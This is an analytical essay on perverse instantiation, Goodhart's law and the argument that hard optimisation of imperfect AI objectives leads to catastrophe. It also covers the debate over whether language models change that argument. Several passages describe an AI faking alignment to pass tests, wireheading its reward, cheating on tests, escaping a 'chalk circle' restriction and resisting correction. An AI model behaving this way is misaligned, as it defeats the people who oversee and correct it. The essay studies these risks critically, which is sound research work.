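# Perverse instantiation and Goodhart's law as an argument for AI catastrophe, and how much optimisation it assumes

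## The argument, and what "optimisation pressure" means

Perverse instantiation occurs when an AI system satisfies a stated objective in a way that the people who set it did not intend and would reject. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose examples include an AI told to make people smile. Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, imagines a milder case in which an AI assigned to improve schoolchildren's grades gives them the answers to the next test, so their grades rise but they learn nothing.

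The true goal is what the people who set an objective want, which in the school's case was learning. A proxy is a measurable or stated objective that stands in for the true goal, as grades do here. Machine-learning researchers use a related term, reward hacking (or specification gaming), for getting a high score from a reward or a test without doing the intended task.

The words "would reject" matter in the definition because designers may welcome a result they did not foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it played Move 37, which it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Its programmers had not foreseen the move, but nobody called it a failure. Wolf-Brenner takes the case as evidence that Bostrom's definition, which refers to violating the programmers' intentions, is too vague, because nobody can intend in advance a solution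 that they are asking a machine to find. The complaint is fair, but asking whether the designers would object once they saw the result resolves most of it.

Bostrom's concern was catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a comparably large, irreversible loss. The argument runs roughly as follows. Any objective people write down is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Mild optimisation of a decent stand-in does good, but hard optimisation makes the two diverge. So a powerful enough AI would bring about a catastrophe with almost any objective, without malice or malfunction. Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 12* lists perverse instantiation among the "malignant" failures, those that involve extinction, and notes that they presuppose a great deal of success, because somebody must first have built an unprecedentedly competent agent. The argument depends heavily on the phrase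 "powerful enough", which leaves open what exactly the AI must have enough of.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law, the best-known name for the idea that proxies fail under pressure, comes from monetary economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had picked looked worst affected. The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this in July 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

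In his later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart explains that he had meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In discussions of AI, Goodhart's law is the claim that a proxy stops tracking the true goal once something optimises it hard enough. The claim doesn't specify how much optimisation that takes or how bad the result will be. In Goodhart's own case, a forecasting relationship broke down.

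Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Garrabrant illustrated all four with basketball in *New paper* (2018), his announcement on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI alignment.

In the regressional mechanism, whoever selects for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6'3". Every inexact measure has this defect, so nobody can avoid it. It is also fairly gentle. Suppose that the proxy equals the true goal plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An option that scores four points above average on the proxy is then, on average, two points above average on the true goal.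 The person choosing is disappointed but still better off. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out, with noise of this kind and no other mechanism at work, a higher proxy score always brings a better expected result. (Heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, can spoil even that.)

The extremal mechanism can turn gains into losses. People observe a correlation under ordinary conditions, but selecting for very high scores leads to conditions far from ordinary, where the correlation may no longer hold. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Statisticians have the same problem when they fit a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the range of their data, then use the line far outside that range.

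Causal failures, by contrast, need very little optimisation pressure. The proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy leaves the goal unchanged, as when someone takes up basketball to get taller. A teacher can break the link between marks and learning in an afternoon by overwriting the marks in the register. In adversarial failures, other agents learn what the proxy is and game it for their own ends, as when aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height. Goodhart's central banks were at least close to this, since his explanation was that people subject to a control have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target.

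A broken proxy is weak evidence of hard optimisation, because it might have broken under only slight optimisation. The argument for catastrophe relies mainly on the extremal mechanism, in which the damage grows as a search moves further from familiar conditions, and on the adversarial mechanism if the AI ends up with aims that differ from its designers'.

### Three ways to measure the pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. One way to measure it is by how rare the selected outcome would be by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) ranks the possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. The best of 1,000 random options is typically about a one-in-a-thousand outcome, which is about 10 bits because the base-2 logarithm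 of 1,000 is just under 10. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome is about 40. Each extra bit doubles the number of random tries a blind search would need, so blind search quickly becomes impractical. As an example, Yudkowsky notes that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

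The figure depends on which outcomes are counted as possible and how likely each was initially. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, handles this with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the number exactly for the vast majority of real problems. The figure also measures achievement, and the same achievement can take different amounts of effort. One searcher may reach a one-in-a-thousand outcome by trying a thousand options, while another reaches it by knowing where to look. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposes calling the achievement "power" and the effort "pressure", a sensible distinction that other writers on the subject tend to blur.

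For language models the usual measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far a model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference model, normally the same model before optimisation. Draw many outputs from the new model. For each one, divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old, take the logarithm, and average the results:

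KL(new ‖ old) = average over new outputs x of log [ p_new(x) / p_old(x) ]

If nothing has changed, the KL divergence between the old and new models is zero. If the old model gave a certain answer one time in a thousand and the new one always gives it, the divergence is log 1,000, which is about 6.9 natural-logarithm units (nats) or 10 bits, the same as the rarity measure. For a procedure that draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, when n is 1,000. This is less than 10 bits because the best of a thousand draws lands outside the top thousandth more than a third of the time.

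Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. A model can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without raising any score. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards outputs that earn reward, both improved and spoiled the results at a much higher KL than picking the best of n samples did.

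The crudest measure is the amount of training, such as the number of steps or the computing time, which is easy to record. Within a single run, KL divergence rises with it (roughly as the square of the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty). The amount of training is a poor guide for comparing runs, because steps vary in size and in how much the model learns from them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses an idealised version. It considers all the models that a training process might produce, keeps only the top fraction by proxy score, and lets that fraction shrink towards zero. Keeping one model in a thousand is again about 10 bits of selection, but the selection is among possible models, whereas Yudkowsky's bits describe selection among outcomes in the world. A training process that selects a one-in-a-thousand model does not necessarily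 produce an agent that can bring about one-in-a-thousand events.

### Training pressure and the agent's own search

Training pressure is the optimisation that the training process applies to a model's behaviour. The agent's own search is the optimisation that a system carries out when it looks for ways to reach a goal. A network that names the animal in a photograph is the product of an enormous amount of training pressure but doesn't weigh up plans when it answers, while a chess program can search millions of positions without any training. The extreme case of own search is a maximiser, an agent that always picks the option it expects to score highest on its objective. Bostrom's thought experiments are about agents close to this extreme.

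The two kinds of optimisation may also aim at different things. Training pressure acts on a score that the designers chose, whereas a trained agent, if it searches for anything, searches for whatever training happened to instil. Maier and colleagues use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its training objective. They give three reasons why this belief is false in practice: the network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are a finite and often biased sample of the world, and training stops short of the best solution available. One of their examples is a vision model that learns to recognise insects in natural photographs but fails when an insect appears on an unusual background, because it had partly learned to recognise leaves.

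Even so, Maier and colleagues' own argument moves from optimisation by training to optimisation by the trained agent. Their mathematics concerns models selected by ever-stronger training, but their conclusion concerns agents that resist correction and escape human control. To connect the two, they rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain sub-goals (staying in operation, acquiring resources) help with almost any final goal. They reason that training will favour models that protect themselves because such models score higher. It may, but only if resisting people raises scores during training, which depends on the training environment. A model that picked up this habit would also have to search capably for the habit to matter much outside training. Their remedy, stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity, has the same gap, because it limits the training pressure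 directly but the finished agent's search only indirectly.

Two papers from 2026 show how much the meaning of "pressure" can vary. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), pressure is how aggressively a system of AI agents searches against the component that evaluates its work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where a model's true score peaks and then falls as the proxy score keeps rising. It then considers an agent whose easiest way to get a high score is to act on the humans who define and enforce that score. The paper correctly labels this second step as its own inference, which the experiments do not establish.

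### The argument in four premises

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set the argument out in a form definite enough to examine. They take no side on whether its conclusion is true. Their interest is in what a formal model would have to contain before anyone could use it to evaluate the argument, and they make no claim that this version is new or the best one. In somewhat plainer words than theirs, the premises are these:

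1. People specify goals imperfectly. Concepts such as "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" rest on abstractions and assumptions that are hard to ground in physics and so hard to capture formally.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, because an agent can modify almost anything there or dismantle it for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and their surroundings. They are also likely to object to disruption that they could survive, which may give the agent a reason to get rid of them beforehand.
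4. Restrictions on what the agent may do fail if the agent is strong enough, because the real world offers so many ways around them.

The second premise also covers goals that don't sound greedy. A seemingly harmless AI that hacks itself and sets its own reward to the maximum might then serve its goal best by making sure it survives for a very long time or by running many copies of itself at high speed, both of which take resources.

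Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with a powerful robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to carry out its instructions, build a helper from some of its own parts (the order didn't forbid helpers), rub out the chalk, or use a trick nobody had foreseen. All four premises must hold for the conclusion to follow, but a single way out of the circle is enough for the fourth to hold.

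The first premise does not require a powerful AI, since the example of the school and its grades already satisfies it. The other premises depend on how much optimisation the agent can do. An agent must search widely before it discovers that taking its surroundings apart would serve its goal, whereas the AI that hands out test answers has found a much easier strategy. The third premise concerns disruption "taken to the extreme", and the fourth a "sufficiently powerful agent". In each case, the optimisation is the agent's own search. Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and leave open whether such agents are realistic.

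They also explain why direct evidence is hard to get. A model that could inform the debate would need, among other things, an environment whose parts an agent can take apart and an outcome that represents human extinction. Many existing test environments have no such outcome. A model with all the required features might be too complicated to analyse, and a real-world experiment would require building increasingly powerful AI, which is itself the risky step. It is therefore much easier to use existing systems to test the separate premises, and how proxies behave at a given optimisation pressure, than to test the conclusion.

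### Weak, uniform and quantitative versions

Kovarik and colleagues call the conclusion Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. The version that their four premises support is the weak one: virtually any goal, if an agent pursues it to the extreme, results in human extinction. Everything turns on the order of the quantifiers, "for every" and "there is":

- Weak: for virtually every goal there is some amount of optimisation at which pursuing that goal leads to extinction.
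- Uniform: there is some amount of optimisation beyond which pursuing virtually any goal leads to extinction.

The claim that everybody has some weight they cannot lift is weaker than the claim that there is a weight nobody can lift. Similarly, on the weak version of the argument, every goal becomes deadly at some amount of optimisation, which may be modest for one goal and astronomical for another. On the uniform version, a single amount makes every goal deadly. The uniform version follows from the weak one if more optimisation never makes a deadly goal safe again and one of the dangerous amounts is the largest. With infinitely many goals, there may be no largest amount. If there is one, it is set by the goal that stays safe under the most optimisation, so it is no help to somebody who wants to know about the particular goal they are about to give to a machine.

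"Virtually" leaves room for exceptions. An agent whose goal is to shut down immediately has no reason to disrupt anything, and people could conceivably specify their values perfectly, although doing so might take too much effort to be practical.

A quantitative version is any claim that relates the goal, the amount of optimisation behind it and how good or bad the outcome is. Kovarik and colleagues do not offer one, though it is the version people would need to make a decision about a real system.

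Someone can accept the weak version and still expect no catastrophe. Every bridge would collapse under some load, yet people sensibly drive across bridges. The amount of optimisation that would be dangerous may be more than any real system can reach. Designers may also choose goals that do not call for unlimited optimisation, such as following a rule. Or they may optimise until things start to get worse, then improve the specification before continuing. Kovarik and colleagues think this last approach is promising but not a complete solution, because the correction process can also become a target of optimisation. For example, an AI continually trained on human feedback is, in effect, maximising long-term human approval.

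Whether correction works depends on three thresholds of optimisation. Past the first, more optimisation makes the result worse. Past the second, the result is worse than if nobody had optimised. The third is extinction. A school that begins to reward test results may well teach better for a while. If it pushes harder, lessons shrink to test practice, and each further push does harm, although the pupils still know more than they did before the scheme began. If it pushes harder still, they know less than they did before the scheme. No pressure a school can put on grades comes near the third threshold.

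With a powerful AI, the distances between the thresholds affect whether people get a warning they can use. If extinction lies far beyond the point where more optimisation starts to do harm, people will see their objective going wrong while they can still change it. They may get no usable warning if an agent can cover that distance before anybody notices a decline, or if the early decline looks like success.

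## An AI told to make people smile

Bostrom gives a two-line example in *Superintelligence* of an AI whose final goal is "Make us smile". The perverse instantiation is to paralyse people's facial muscles into "constant beaming smiles". Whoever set the goal presumably wanted the AI to make people smile by pleasing them, perhaps with jokes. But the goal specifies only smiles, and paralysis produces more of them, more reliably, than jokes would.

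The obvious response is to rule out paralysis. Bostrom tries this and other repairs, which the philosopher John Danaher retraces in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If the programmers ask for smiles without direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they drop smiles, which were only a sign of happiness, and ask the AI to make people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres to keep people in permanent bliss.

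Banning interference with the facial muscles removes one method but keeps smiling as the proxy, so the AI moves to the next-best method. Asking for happiness is a more serious repair because it replaces smiling with a proxy much closer to the true goal. It still fails, because the AI can satisfy the request by producing a pleasant brain state, which is only part of what people mean by a happy life.

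Programmers might instead stop describing the goal and give the AI a reward signal to maximise, which is far easier to code than happiness. The AI can then wirehead, meaning that it hacks the signal, as in Kovarik and colleagues' example. Animals have a similar incentive, as *Superintelligence 12* points out, but they mostly have to act in the outside world to change how they feel, whereas an AI could change its reward signal directly.

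### Ten paperclips

All these goals involve getting as much as possible of something, but setting a modest goal instead may not solve the problem. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12* reduces the number to ten. The AI makes the ten paperclips quickly, then never stops checking them.

Say the AI scores 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. Its expected score is then the probability that they exist. A sensible agent never puts that probability at exactly 1, because its sensors could be faulty or it could have miscounted. Perhaps one count leaves it 99.99% sure and a second leaves it 99.999% sure. Stopping adds nothing to the expected score and another check adds a little, so it checks again, or makes spare paperclips in case some of the first ten were defective. Bostrom imagines it building an enormous computer to think through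 obscure ways it might have failed.

Much of this assumes that checks carry no penalty. If each check cuts the remaining doubt tenfold but lowers the AI's score by a millionth of a point, the AI stops once it is 99.9999% sure, because the next check would gain less than it loses. Programmers would still have to define the penalty, and a penalty for using electricity, say, is one more proxy that the AI could get around by using somebody else's. Still, penalising effort makes an agent behave very differently. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons and goals that take few resources to satisfy as further ways to make vast projects unattractive.

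Another option is to let the AI stop when it is 95% sure it has succeeded. Bostrom answers that it might reach 95% by some route no human would think of. This reply is weaker than the one about endless checking, where the arithmetic shows that a maximiser will carry on, because it shows only that an easily satisfied agent could do something strange. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of it, since it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before it can be dismissed.

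### Wishes, and why the best answer should be a strange one

The idea of a wish granted too literally is much older than computers, and appears in the stories of King Midas and of genies in lamps. *Superintelligence 12* traces its application to AI back to *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story of 1947. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Bostrom's example also relies heavily on people being unable to interrupt the machine in time.

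In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replaces the genie with a mindless device, the "Outcome Pump", which uses a time machine to reset time until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome, and the list of conditions grows towards a complete record of everything the user values. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

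The pump is unusually useful here because the strength of its optimisation can be adjusted. In one setting it changes a fair coin's odds from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails, which is about one bit of optimisation. If a user asks for something too improbable, the device breaks down. The explosion comes from rewarding the mother's distance from the building without limit. A user who asked only that his mother be outside would mostly get one of the ordinary ways people leave burning buildings, such as being rescued by firefighters or falling from a window. A bad wish can therefore kill even at a low setting, and high settings add outcomes nobody would have thought to forbid.

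Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation* (2016), turned this into a general claim: for most objectives that people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring option lies at a strange extreme. His example also involves smiles. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. If the AI has a mass *M* of material and each face uses a mass *m*, it can make

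number of faces = *M* / *m*

and this is largest when *m* is as small as possible. Nobody asked for tiny faces. The objective left size free, and the pursuit of number pushed size to its limit. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that optimising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes.

Edge instantiation therefore involves more than ambiguity. Many odd objects count as smiles, and an AI that picked one at random might surprise its designers, but an AI that picks the highest-scoring one will surprise them systematically. The claim fits less well when the best value is not an extreme, as with a thermostat set to 20°C, in the middle of its range. Even so, a maximiser with the thermostat's goal would have the same reason as the paperclip maker to become ever more certain that it had succeeded, so it would take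 extreme precautions.

Yudkowsky expects simple patches to fail, and he illustrates this with an agent told to fill a cauldron. The agent floods the workshop because 4,000 buckets of water score higher than four under its objective. If the programmers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds helpers to do the carrying. If they give no extra credit beyond four buckets, it floods the workshop to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. If they tell it to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, flooding is still acceptable, and another part of its reasoning, such as a preference for plans that use less disk space, might happen to select it.

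He presents this as a hypothesis, which assumes that human values are too complex to write out in full and that intelligence does not by itself make an agent care about what people meant. He also grants that the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents. An AI that learned to value smiles might at first have only pleasant ways to produce them, and it would look well behaved until it acquired other options.

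### Four assumptions about power

Bostrom never states how much optimisation the AI applies to making people smile. Thinking of paralysing their faces into smiles takes hardly any, since a person can easily come up with the idea. Preferring this to telling jokes requires an agent that considers nothing except smiles. Doing it to eight billion people requires abilities that no person, company or government has. The example assumes that the AI is a literal maximiser with a very wide set of options and a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that people get no second try.

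An agent that adopts the first adequate plan it finds, rather than maximising smiles, would probably tell jokes, because most searches for "ways to make people smile" would turn up jokes first. Yudkowsky is right that such an agent does not rule out paralysing people's faces, but a plan that an agent merely permits is much less of a worry than one it seeks out. The instruction is still ambiguous, and the agent does harm about as often as the plans it finds early happen to be harmful. The danger therefore depends on where it looks first, and any stage that ranks plans by a narrow score brings back some of the danger of a maximiser.

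Suppose instead that the AI is a maximiser but can only send text messages. It can joke, flatter, nag people to smile at their phones, or perhaps pay them to. This is still perverse instantiation, and it could be unpleasant or manipulative, but the AI could not paralyse anyone. That is reassuring only to the extent that the limits hold. Text can persuade people to act on the AI's behalf, which is one of the ways out of the chalk circle in Kovarik and colleagues' argument. Yudkowsky's point about later options also applies, because an AI's good behaviour when it has few options is poor evidence of how it would behave with many.

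Without a decisive advantage, the AI might paralyse the faces of people in a hospital ward or a town before police, governments or other AI systems stopped it. That could be a terrible accident, but it would not cause human extinction. Bostrom's case that the AI would have such an advantage rests on a separate thesis, that the first superintelligence could overpower all other intelligences. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the idea that an "almost omnipotent" machine would soon follow a human-level one. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the same reading guide, he also rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If Davis is right, an AI could be very good at finding perverse plans but unable to carry out the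 worst of them.

The assumption that people get no second try mostly follows from the other three. People lose the chance to correct the AI if it can stop them or if they are dead. If they keep that chance, perverse instantiation becomes a series of faults that each do some harm and are then repaired. The programmers in Bostrom's example get several second tries, but only hypothetically, and their repairs keep failing. The example is good evidence that repairs thought up in advance will miss things, but weaker evidence about repairs that engineers make after watching a system misbehave.

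The result is strange because of the maximiser and the options it has, and it is final because the system has a decisive advantage. A system could be a maximiser with such options and lack a decisive advantage, or the reverse. Whether developers actually train maximisers is a separate question, covered in a later case.

### "It would know what we meant"

Many readers object more directly that a superintelligence that mistakes paralysis for joy seems rather stupid. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a machine this confused about human pleasure would be equally confused about much else, including things it needs to know to avoid damaging itself, and so would never become powerful. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* made a related point about an AI asked to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anybody or disturbing the world. The reader saw no reason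 to suppose that the AI would understand the first half of that request if it couldn't understand the second.

Bostrom replies that the AI may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant. Its final goal is still to make people happy in whatever sense the code defines, so it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might study the programmers' intentions closely so that it can pretend to share them. Nate Soares similarly argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, which may not be what anybody intended. The slogan for this reply, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", comes from Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI.

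People often cite the psychologist Steven Pinker on the same side as Loosemore, but the 2014 passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12* is about motive. Pinker argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that fears of conquest project the psychology of ambitious men onto machines. Bostrom can accept the first point and argue that, if intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply the goal of doing what people meant either. The AI told to make people smile has no urge to dominate anyone, and takes control only because control helps it produce smiles.

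The reply is logically sound, because an AI that understands what we mean won't necessarily comply. But Loosemore also objected, as Danaher mentions, that the example presupposes a particular way of building AI, in which programmers first write a goal in code and a superintelligence later pursues it. Bensinger argued that the programmers couldn't just write "do what we mean", because they would have to install that instruction in an early version of the system, too simple to understand it, and so would have to spell out the meaning themselves. By the time the system understood the instruction better than they did, it would already be pursuing their imperfect definition and would have no reason to change it.

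### Language models change the order of events

Language models reversed this order. They could interpret everyday requests years before anyone could call them superintelligent, and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict this ability would come so early. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they once did.

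Barnett's claim is narrower than many of his critics took it to be. He agrees that MIRI never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He says MIRI had two separate worries, that it would be hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and hard to make an AI care about maximising it. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-4 went a long way towards resolving the first. Anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a sensible answer. Because people can read and use that answer, it gives them more than a machine that only understands them internally.

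Barnett supports his reading of the history with a 2017 talk in which Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding the room in *Fantasia* and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron. A year later, without relying on the history, he again argued that language models mostly do what the user intended, unlike the AI in the old thought experiments, which follows a flawed goal to its logical extreme.

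Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He wrote that the hard part was always getting a particular thing into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes that thing bigger and the job more delicate. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying much the same and pointing out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. He and Barnett agree on what MIRI believed about understanding, but disagree about whether a usable source of human judgement, outside the AI's preferences, counts as progress on the problem.

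One commenter thought that it doesn't, because a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody believes this would solve alignment. Another replied that the comparison is unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be built into the system and share its knowledge. A third asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having any of its own.

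The most useful reply is from Vojta Kovarik, the lead author of the four-premise argument. He was willing to say that current language models *do* care about people's preferences. His concern is whether powerful AIs would care robustly, which includes whether their good behaviour would survive a large increase in optimisation pressure. Barnett's case doesn't settle this. Barnett describes the problem as specifying a function that somebody can optimise safely, but he counts a solution as adequate if its judgement is about as good as a person's, which is a different standard. A model may rate ordinary outcomes as well as its users do and still mistakenly give its highest rating to some bizarre outcome that no user would ever describe to it. A maximiser that used the model's ratings as its objective would search for such outcomes.

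People don't have to use a language model that way, and in everyday use they don't. Barnett is right that the literal-minded genie is a poor description of these systems, and this weakens the argument for catastrophe somewhat. The argument had implied that failures to capture what people mean would be common and hard to patch at every level of ability. Developers got past many of these failures by training models on vast amounts of human writing and feedback, a method Bostrom's example leaves out. The argument now has to rest on what happens under more optimisation pressure. A reply in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* suggests that a model trained on human feedback might follow instructions only until it can earn better feedback by deceiving the people who give it. Some AI agents already knowingly cheat on their tests, which shows on a small scale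 that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

The dispute has since moved to how good an AI's motives need to be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that AIs with quite alien motives might still behave reliably enough, even in situations unlike their training. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down chances to gain power.

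### Goals in plain English

If a system understands English, its owners can give it a goal in English. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) base a case for safety on this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their "language agent" is a language model surrounded by ordinary software that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. The software repeatedly prompts the model with those sentences to get the agent's next action. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, such agents were placed in a simulated town, and one spent a day persuading its neighbours to vote for it.

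Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast such agents with an older one that researchers tried to train to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. With a language agent, the researchers could have written "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense would have filled in what the instruction left out. A language agent is also easier to monitor, because its plans are written in sentences that a person or a weaker AI can read before it acts.

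They attach numbers to this, as an illustration. Carlsmith had earlier split the risk into four steps: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, some unsafe systems seek power, they gain enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Given that somebody builds human-level AI, his estimates multiply to about 10%:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

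Language agents, on their view, make the first and third steps "very substantially" less likely and the second moderately so. If that means dividing by ten and by two, the result is

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05%. If it means cutting the first and third steps by half and the second by a quarter, the result is about 1.9%. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 40, and nothing except the translation of two adverbs into numbers has changed. They show which steps the argument bears on, but they can't carry much weight as estimates.

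The weak point is the model inside the agent. The agent's owners state its goal in English, but developers used numerical objectives to train the model that interprets the English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves list human feedback among the kinds of training prone to misspecified rewards. They consider the worry that a future model might have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, and that anything it stored in the agent's memory would be readable. That described the agents of 2023 fairly. Developers have since trained models directly on long agentic tasks, so a model can hardly be unaware that its outputs lead to actions, and a numerical reward again shapes how it acts.

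Readers of the essay raised further doubts, including about how to protect the underlying model against attacks. Kirk-Giannini later stressed that the claim covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. An agent that does exactly what its owner intends would still help an owner who wanted to cause harm.

### Would anybody give it the power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead dispute the assumption that the AI would gain a decisive advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less critical work. A robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might, if it took this literally, ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI that misreads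 commands, such as one to make people smile, would fail such tests long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They regard the paperclip catastrophe as a "speculative" risk, and expect agents built to maximise one objective over long periods in the open world to be more ineffective than dangerous.

The objection is very strong against an AI that misunderstands its orders. But Bostrom's AI understands them. It can work out which behaviour its testers want and supply it for as long as they can change its goal. Early tests would then remove the clumsy systems but pass both the well-meaning ones and those that pretend well. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Defenders can look inside the system, use other AIs to detect lies, and put several layers of protection between the AI and anything important. This may well be enough, particularly against a system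 only slightly more capable than its testers. Their objection at least means that anyone who defends the smile example must also assume an AI that plans far ahead and never gives away its pretence. Danaher warns that assuming such behaviour significantly undermines what anyone can claim to know.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes that adopters are so careful. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the users who matter most (AI companies, governments and armed forces) adopt early. In 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. Around the same time, the company was among four that won US defence contracts worth 800 million dollars in total. A chatbot's offensive output is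 very different from an AI's control over anything lethal, but the episode shows that an obvious public failure need not lead to the shutdown and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The best reply to them is Yudkowsky's observation that an agent can behave well simply because it has no better option. This reply doesn't assume that adopters are reckless or that the AI lies. An AI that values smiles and can only tell jokes will pass every test honestly. Gradual deployment is a good defence if each expansion of the AI's role adds a few new options, because the first perverse plan will then probably be small enough to survive and correct. The defence is much weaker if one upgrade to the AI's abilities adds a great many options at once, since the earlier tests covered none of them.

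## A theorem about objectives that leave something out

An AI told to make people smile goes wrong because the instruction leaves out nearly everything else they want. Stuart Russell, whom Yudkowsky credits with the observation behind edge instantiation, described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Anyone who cares about one of those variables may strongly dislike the result.

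A modest target doesn't remove the problem, as with the ten paperclips. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes an AI that has to keep a factory's output at 15 widgets. The AI gains by pushing the variance in output to an extreme low, for instance by seizing control of the factory's suppliers.

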